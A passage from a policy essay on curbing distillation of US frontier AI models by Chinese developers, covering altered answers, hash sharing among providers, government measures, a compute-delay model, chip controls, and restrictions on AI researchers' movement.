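Giving wrong answers on purpose did surprisingly little to weaken the student model in Jiang's experiment. When 30 percent of the training answers were wrong, the student's conversation rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose slightly. A provider that did this to everyone would make nearly a third of its answers wrong and gain little protection.

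The three US agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. That spares most customers, but those the provider suspects by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and might base decisions on them. Blocking a request is fairer, because the customer can see the problem and complain. The agencies also report that Chinese developers look for such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect, so the alterations would have to be subtle enough to pass.

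### Pooling evidence

A developer sees only the requests that reach its own service. If a rival splits its requests evenly among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, none of the three companies sees the whole campaign. Cloud companies also promise their customers privacy. CNAS quotes a guarantee from Amazon's cloud service that it does not share users' inputs or outputs with the models' developers. Intermediaries that pass requests on to several providers can also hide the customer's identity.

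The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and intermediaries to compare their records. CNAS suggests that they exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. If two companies have the same hash, they know they have seen the same prompt without having to show each other the text. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos. Comparing hashes works best when the prompts are identical, because changing a word normally changes an ordinary hash completely.

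CNAS thinks that legal uncertainty slows such cooperation. Competitors that share information may worry about antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. CNAS therefore wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that companies may share technical signs of distillation. Nobody has published a measurement of how much more distillation companies would catch by sharing them. Sharing could do little harm to honest customers if it leaves out names and readable prompts. Toner prefers such measures because they also help against other misuse.

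### Keeping the strongest models back

Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query, and Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against the Mythos models it withheld. If a laboratory waits three months before it sells access to a new model, distillers have to wait as well, unless another company sells a similar model in the meantime.

Withholding a model has less benefit if a weaker model works just as well as a teacher, which the OpenThoughts experiments showed is possible. It also prevents honest customers from using the model, including companies that could use it to find flaws in their own software. A laboratory might have good reasons to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but doing so has serious drawbacks as a way to stop copying.

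### What has the US government done?

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign developers, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The office promised that the government would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the foreign developers accountable.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
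|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises information for American developers and action against foreign distillers | In effect since April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Requires regular assessments and a public list of offenders, and authorizes sanctions | Passed a House committee unanimously in April, but was not law in mid-November |
| Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Recommends detection, altered answers and shared information | Published in September, not binding |
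| Bill on federal guidance | Has a federal standards agency develop guidance on distillation attacks | Became public in October |
| Entity List | Requires a license to supply listed foreign companies | No listing over distillation by mid-October |

On November 15, Hansen was still urging the government to adopt H.R. 8283 (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The October bill has sponsors from both parties (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

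The Commerce Department uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular foreign organizations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. So China has influenced American policy even without taking a formal countermeasure. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". As of mid-October, no Entity List action over distillation had followed, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

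Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from using Claude. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not currently treat API answers as exports that require a license. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips, but it might not require Amazon to reject DeepSeek's prompts. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from serving named distillers, and wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access.

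A legal ban would add little against distillers that already use false names to evade Anthropic's rules. Sanctions could do more against the resellers, which need payment services and rented servers. CNAS would target the resellers first and impose full sanctions on the Chinese developers only if they keep distilling.

The Chinese developers have mostly adapted to defenses. The agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and OpenAI has called these efforts a "maturing ecosystem". A measure that works now may therefore be much less useful within months.

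### How much time would success buy?

Suppose distillation lets a follower get as much out of its computing power as it would get from *k* times as much without distillation. Its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, grows by a factor of *g* per year. If distillation ends, the follower loses the factor *k* and has to make it up through ordinary growth:

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

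Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation saves severalfold but probably not tenfold, so a reasonable range for *k* is 3 to 5. A value of 1.5 is closer to the view of Lambert and Millidge, who expect developers to find good substitutes. The growth rate is an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

| Saving from distillation (*k*) | Delay if *g* = 5 | Delay if *g* = 10 | Delay if *g* = 20 |
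|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 | 12.0 months | 8.4 months | 6.4 months |

With *g* at 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no other savings would be a year behind. If distillation cut the computing power it needed by a factor of three, the lag would be 6.3 months. But Kimi K3 was only about three to four months behind in July. The actual lag may be shorter because followers save more than threefold in total, because their growth is faster, or because the leaders don't put their whole advantage in computing power into a single model.

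The formula assumes that distillation stops completely and that nothing replaces it. Suppose a developer loses access to Claude, which gave it a threefold saving, but gets a twofold saving from open-weight teachers. Its saving then falls by a factor of only 1.5, and the delay shrinks from 5.7 months to 2.1. The delay is the same if the developer instead keeps enough access to closed models for a twofold saving. Followers also keep the answers they have already collected and can distill one another's models, so the delay would not begin all at once.

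The delay also doesn't grow from year to year if *g* stays the same, so a follower that loses 5.7 months remains 5.7 months behind where it would have been. But CNAS has a reason to expect worse for the follower, because models increasingly help with AI research. MiniMax already says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If having weaker models also slows a follower's research, *g* falls. If *g* fell from 10 to 8 when the threefold saving disappeared, the follower would be 6.9 months behind its old path after one year and 8.1 months after two.

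If AI research sped up everywhere, raising *g* to 100 for leaders and followers alike, a threefold loss would set a follower back only 2.9 months. But each month would matter more, because models would improve as much in one month as they used to in two.

Ahmed reports that the gap may now be as long as nine months. The increase from about four months is close to the 5.7 in the table, but it is probably too early to credit the crackdown for it. Anthropic introduced preserved thinking at the end of August, and a follower needs weeks or months to turn answers into a finished model, so much of the effect should still be to come.

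### Chip controls

US export controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation strengthen each other. Distillation weakens the controls by giving a follower some of the benefit of chips in American data centers. The controls limit what a follower can do with distilled answers, because it needs its own chips for reinforcement learning and to serve its customers.

Suppose stricter controls halve a follower's computing power. With *g* at 10, that alone delays it by 3.6 months. If it also loses a threefold compute saving from distillation, its effective compute falls by a factor of six and the delay is 9.3 months, the sum of the two separate delays. The combined delay might be longer, because a developer that can't ask Claude for worked solutions has to generate them on its own chips, and it would have fewer of those. On the other hand, a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive,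 so developers would try harder to get around the defenses.

The government acted more forcefully on chips than on distillation in the autumn of 2026. A Commerce Department rule restricts sales to data centers that rent out computing power in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licenses for five additional countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Later that month, the department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others on the Entity List. The department cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips but did not say they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

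### What can the evidence on employees tell us?

Non-competes and trade secret laws slowed job moves but did not stop them, and some inventors found ways around the agreements. Developers who are blocked from distilling a closed model also have alternatives, because they can distill an open-weight model or pay experts to write training examples.

Restrictions on changing jobs also reduced learning that nobody wanted to prevent, and patents fell by 14 to 18 percent after an average tightening of non-compete law. Measures against distillation could do similar harm if they stop a university from studying how models reason or a hospital from testing a small model of its own. They could also hurt American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, since those models would improve more slowly.

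But the 14 to 18 percent figure should not be applied to distillation. An inventor may work less hard if competitors can't hire her, but blocking distillation has no such effect on a model. Leading firms also learn from the people they hire, so they learn less when fewer people change jobs. A frontier laboratory learns little from the answers of weaker models, and blocking a distiller mainly reduces its revenue. Blocking may even increase the laboratory's incentive to do research, as Arrow's argument would predict, because rivals copy less of the result.

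The restrictions also differ in precision and strength. A non-compete can keep an engineer from using any of her skills at a competitor, while a provider can block attempts to extract reasoning and still answer ordinary questions. The legal changes economists studied were modest, whereas Anthropic reports a cut of at least 90 percent in the data distillers collect. But a distiller can change its methods in days, much faster than an engineer can change careers.

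### How far should containment go?

Anthropic argues for strong measures mainly on safety grounds. It says distillation lets companies release models close to the frontier without safeguards to match their abilities, and accuses Zhipu of distilling cyberattack skills from American models. In its February post, it warned that foreign laboratories could feed unprotected abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. Hansen adds that a larger lead would give American developers more time to make their own models safe.

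A delay of a few months could be valuable. If an American model can find serious software flaws six months before a freely downloadable one can, the owners of that software have six months to repair them. But the delay helps only if someone uses the time. A developer that needs six months longer to build a model may still release it with weak safeguards, because strengthening them is a separate decision. Governments worried about misuse would address safeguards more directly by requiring safety tests for powerful open-weight models, at least where they have jurisdiction over the developer.

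*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) favors sanctions against industrial-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation itself. Fedasiuk considers such a ban unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He thinks a ban that worked would protect two or three frontier laboratories and hurt everyone else who builds models. He also expects that ending the fraudulent campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. This is consistent with the delays of a few months in the table above.

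A broad rule could hurt open research the most. Lambert writes in Interconnects that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on the outputs of Google's Gemini. The OpenThoughts experiments and Olmo 3, which are among the best public sources on how distillation works, also relied on other models' answers. A university that needs a lawyer's approval for every teacher model will do less of this work, while a well-funded company can pay for the lawyer or train its own teacher.

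Critics of H.R. 8283 think it runs this risk because it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, according to Ho Ying-chen (何映辰, 2026) in the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. These terms differ between providers and can change at any time, so a company could in effect change what the government punishes. The critics want penalties to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the bill to explicitly protect open AI development and safety research.

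They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on its list. Such details let outsiders check an accusation. Outsiders were able to spot the wrong dates in the September advisory, for example, because the agencies had named the models and the period.

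## Should the movement of AI researchers be restricted?

A laboratory that blocks every distiller can still lose its methods when researchers leave. Most leading American laboratories are based in California, where courts won't enforce non-competes, so they mainly try to make researchers want to stay. DeepMind, which is based in London, can also make departing researchers wait before they join a competitor. China goes much further by deciding whether some researchers may travel abroad.

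### What laboratories do

News outlets reported on DeepMind's non-competes in Britain in April 2025. Google pays some departing employees to do nothing for up to a year, according to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) adds that the clauses particularly affect people on key projects such as Gemini, and that Google defends them as standard. The terms may have changed since then.

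British employers call a paid absence of this kind garden leave. Keeping ten people idle for a year at $350,000 each, roughly what a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI or Anthropic, costs a laboratory $3.5 million, which is little to spend on protecting a training method worth $100 million. But the laboratory has no reason to count the ten person-years of work that nobody gets.

One proposal the British government has considered would ban non-compete clauses below a salary threshold and cap them at three months above it. The consultation closed on February 18, 2026, according to Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), supports this combination in its response to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. A three-month cap would rule out year-long clauses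 for AI researchers. A long notice period at DeepMind might still have a similar effect, since the CMA lists paid notice among its preferred alternatives.

Laboratories also offer people money, titles and computing power to stay, with mixed results. The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several researchers whom Meta hired at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year. Top researchers told Axios they also care about influence over what a laboratory builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, both of which a rival can offer too.

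Laboratories disclose little about two other measures, vetting staff and dividing knowledge among teams so that few people know a whole method. DeepMind also delays some sensitive papers by six months, but this only keeps ideas from outsiders.

### China's travel controls

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. China already controlled travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, according to the South Korean news site iNews24.

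A second Bloomberg report, on September 28, described a system that also covers the chip industry, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for short trips, and officials plan to add more people to the list. Officials' concern grew after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a purchase Beijing later forced it to undo.

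Rules from China's State Council that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the rules on exporting technology may also face a ban. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns that officials can define such offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. According to the Thai news site RYT9, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules target executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, and that it is still unclear how officials will enforce them.

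### How many departures does it take to pass on an idea?

Most restraints are weaker than an exit ban. Reinmuth and Rockall found that a typical tightening of non-compete law reduced job moves by 31 percent. If a restraint had the same effect on AI researchers, a laboratory that would have lost ten in a year would still lose about seven. With the 64 percent reduction at venture-backed firms, it would lose about four.

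A single departing employee can pass on an idea that fits into a sentence, if they know it and are willing to share it. Suppose everyone who leaves has the same chance of passing a particular idea to a rival, and departures are evenly spaced. The table gives the chance that the idea gets out within a year and the average wait until it does.

| Chance that each person who leaves passes on the idea | 10 departures a year | 7 departures | 4 departures |
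|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65%, 12 months | 52%, 17 months | 34%, 30 months |
| 30% | 97%, 4 months | 92%, 6 months | 76%, 10 months |

Partial restraints therefore delay the spread of ideas. Cutting departures from ten to seven adds about five months to the average wait if few of the people leaving would pass on the idea, and less than two months if many would. Five extra months would be valuable because the best Chinese models have recently trailed the frontier by about four months, but two extra months might not be worth much disruption.

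Judging from the table, a laboratory can also gain more by telling fewer people about an idea than by reducing departures. If it tells only a third as many researchers, the chance that each departure spreads the idea might fall from 30 to 10 percent. Even with ten departures a year, the average wait then rises from 4 months to 12, longer than if the laboratory kept everyone informed and cut departures to four. However, researchers who don't know about a method cannot improve it or notice its mistakes. Vetting lowers the same chance by screening out people who might leak on purpose, but it doesn't change what an honest employee remembers.

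These numbers are only illustrations, and real departures differ from the assumptions in both directions. Trade secret laws seem to reduce job changes most among the most educated engineers, so a restraint may keep the best-informed people from leaving. But rivals also learn from gossip, papers and products, so an idea can get out even if nobody leaves.

### Britain's ban on emigrating craftsmen

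American states cannot stop people from leaving, so studies of state law provide little evidence about what a national ban would do. Even the evidence on moves between states is mixed. Reinmuth and Rockall found no meaningful increase in inventors leaving for other states when non-competes became stricter, but Johnson and colleagues cite a study of Michigan that did find an increase.

For more than a century, Britain tried to stop craftsmen from taking their skills to rival countries. A law of 1719 banned them from doing so and punished anyone who enticed them to go. France kept recruiting key workers anyway, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between the two countries. One recruiter, John Holker of Manchester, worked for the French government for decades, collecting samples and tools and persuading experienced English workmen to move. ERIH's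 *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how Parliament responded with further Acts against exporting machines and against skilled workers going abroad.

Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, trained in an English cotton mill and left for the United States in 1789. He built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory, but he also needed local investors and mechanics.

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the bans from 1780 to 1843 using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. He concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. One of his sources is an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. The customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line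 from a satirical poem, which said that the person who imposes an oath is responsible for it, and they laughed and wrote it down.

Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843, and these also worked badly. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught.

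Jeremy's conclusion is about enforcement and doesn't show that the bans had no effect. Nobody knows how many craftsmen stayed at home because of them, or how much later foreign mills opened as a result. A modern government can also enforce such bans far better. It can check a passport against a list in seconds, so China can probably stop most of the people it names from leaving.

Over the period that Jeremy studied, the know-how that mattered in Britain moved from individual craftsmen to small specialized teams and then into machine tools. The blog post argues that British policy did not keep up as blueprints and hardware became more important than people. AI know-how could similarly move into weights and code as models take over more of the research. Some researchers already expect to lose bargaining power for this reason, according to Axios. Laboratories still pay extraordinary sums for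 the few people who can direct such research, so any case for restricting researchers' movement is probably stronger today than it will be in several years.

### Why restrict anyone?

A laboratory cannot physically secure an idea that someone remembers. If only 20 people know a method that would help a hostile government or a terrorist group do great harm, controlling where those people work might be the only way to keep it from spreading. The restriction would also affect far fewer people than a statewide non-compete law.

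Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a few people who are hard to replace drive most AI teams. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten of the right people might change its mind. Turner did not intend this as an argument for restricting movement, but if he is right, restricting only a few dozen people could protect most of a laboratory's hardest know-how.

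A company's most valuable employees are not always the ones with dangerous knowledge. A researcher who is very good at choosing experiments may know nothing about weapons, while a junior member of a biology team may have seen exactly what a model can do without its safeguards. Samsung had a related problem when junior engineers took its most advanced chip technology to competitors.

Most moves also add little to the danger. More than half of the people who leave DeepMind join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Their leaving may hurt Google's business, but they take dangerous knowledge to companies that already have frontier models and face the same American laws. A laboratory that chooses its own restrictions will naturally aim them at these competitors.

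### What restrictions cost

Restricting AI researchers' movement could reduce innovation, as stricter non-compete laws did in other industries, but a rule covering 20 people would do far less damage than one covering 20,000.

Restrictions can also deter people from joining. DeepMind has recently hired about two researchers for every one who left, so it would hire 20 in a year when ten left. If a restraint prevented three of those departures but also deterred three of the recruits, a 15 percent fall in recruitment, the laboratory would end up no larger. Anthropic hired 22 people for every departure in 2025, and at that rate a 1.4 percent fall in recruitment would cancel the same gain. Fast-growing laboratories therefore have the most to lose from a reputation for making it hard to leave.

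Immigrants may hesitate to start a career in a country they might not be allowed to leave. Bloomberg makes this point about China, where ambitious researchers may now have to choose early whether to stay or go abroad. Those who would have left at 40 may leave at 25, before they have acquired much know-how. That protects existing secrets, but the country loses 15 years of their work. American laboratories would be at greater risk from such a choice if they depend on researchers from abroad, who can go home or to a third country.

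The burden on workers depends on how the restriction is designed. Garden leave at full pay is much easier to bear than an unpaid year, and highly paid researchers can bargain better than most people. But a year is a long time in this field, and money doesn't replace the experience a researcher misses. A travel ban restricts much more of a person's life, especially when it also covers their children.

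Restrictions may also weaken a check on the laboratories. Turner spent months trying to persuade Google not to sign a military contract that lacked limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he resigned after Google signed. His strategy assumed that executives would listen if important people were ready to leave. That threat is less convincing if leaving means a year without research, or if the government can forbid it.

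Other contract terms can make it harder to speak out after leaving. Many DeepMind employees in London signed clauses that forbid them to disparage the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* report that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, some to criticize it openly. One employee told the *Post* that the public often learns about possible harms only from staff. Google replied that it doesn't use the clause against former employees and that new employees now get different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Even a clause that a court would not enforce can frighten people into silence. A researcher on garden leave has another reason for caution, because the company is still paying her.

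### Narrower restrictions

A government or laboratory could restrict what a researcher may reveal, where she may work or how long she must wait.

Confidentiality agreements restrict only what a researcher may reveal, so she can take any job she likes. The CMA lists them among the tools that protect a business while limiting movement less severely than a non-compete. They also apply before anyone resigns, which a non-compete usually does not. Apple is suing OpenAI and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. If that is true, some of the secrets got out during recruitment. The weakness of these agreements is that an employer rarely learns about a private conversation, and a lawsuit cannot erase what a rival's staff have already learned.

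The security argument better supports restricting where researchers can go than restricting every job change. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a license before American citizens and permanent residents could help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. They remained free to work for chip companies elsewhere. A similar rule for AI could stop someone who knows a dangerous method from working for a hostile state's military while leaving her free to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. A government would have to write the list of restricted destinations, since a laboratory would be tempted to fill it with competitors. The rule would most affect researchers whose home country is on the list, so it could deter immigrants whom laboratories want to attract. It would also work only if people obeyed it after leaving the country.

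Waiting periods work best for knowledge that goes out of date quickly. Suppose the details of a training recipe lose half their value every six months. After three months, the cap under consideration in Britain, a recruit's new employer would still get 71 percent of the value. After a year, the longest wait in DeepMind's contracts, it would get 25 percent. Neither wait would do much to keep a researcher's judgment from a competitor, because that judgment stays useful for years.

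Dangerous knowledge may not become outdated in this way. A method for getting a model to help design a virus could remain useful to an attacker long after the model is obsolete, so a wait of three months or a year would only postpone the risk. For the few people who know such methods, a permanent duty of confidentiality and limits on where they can go next would address this risk better than a non-compete. These restrictions would need an explicit exception that lets staff report safety problems to regulators, because the same people are best placed to notice when a laboratory is handling the method carelessly.
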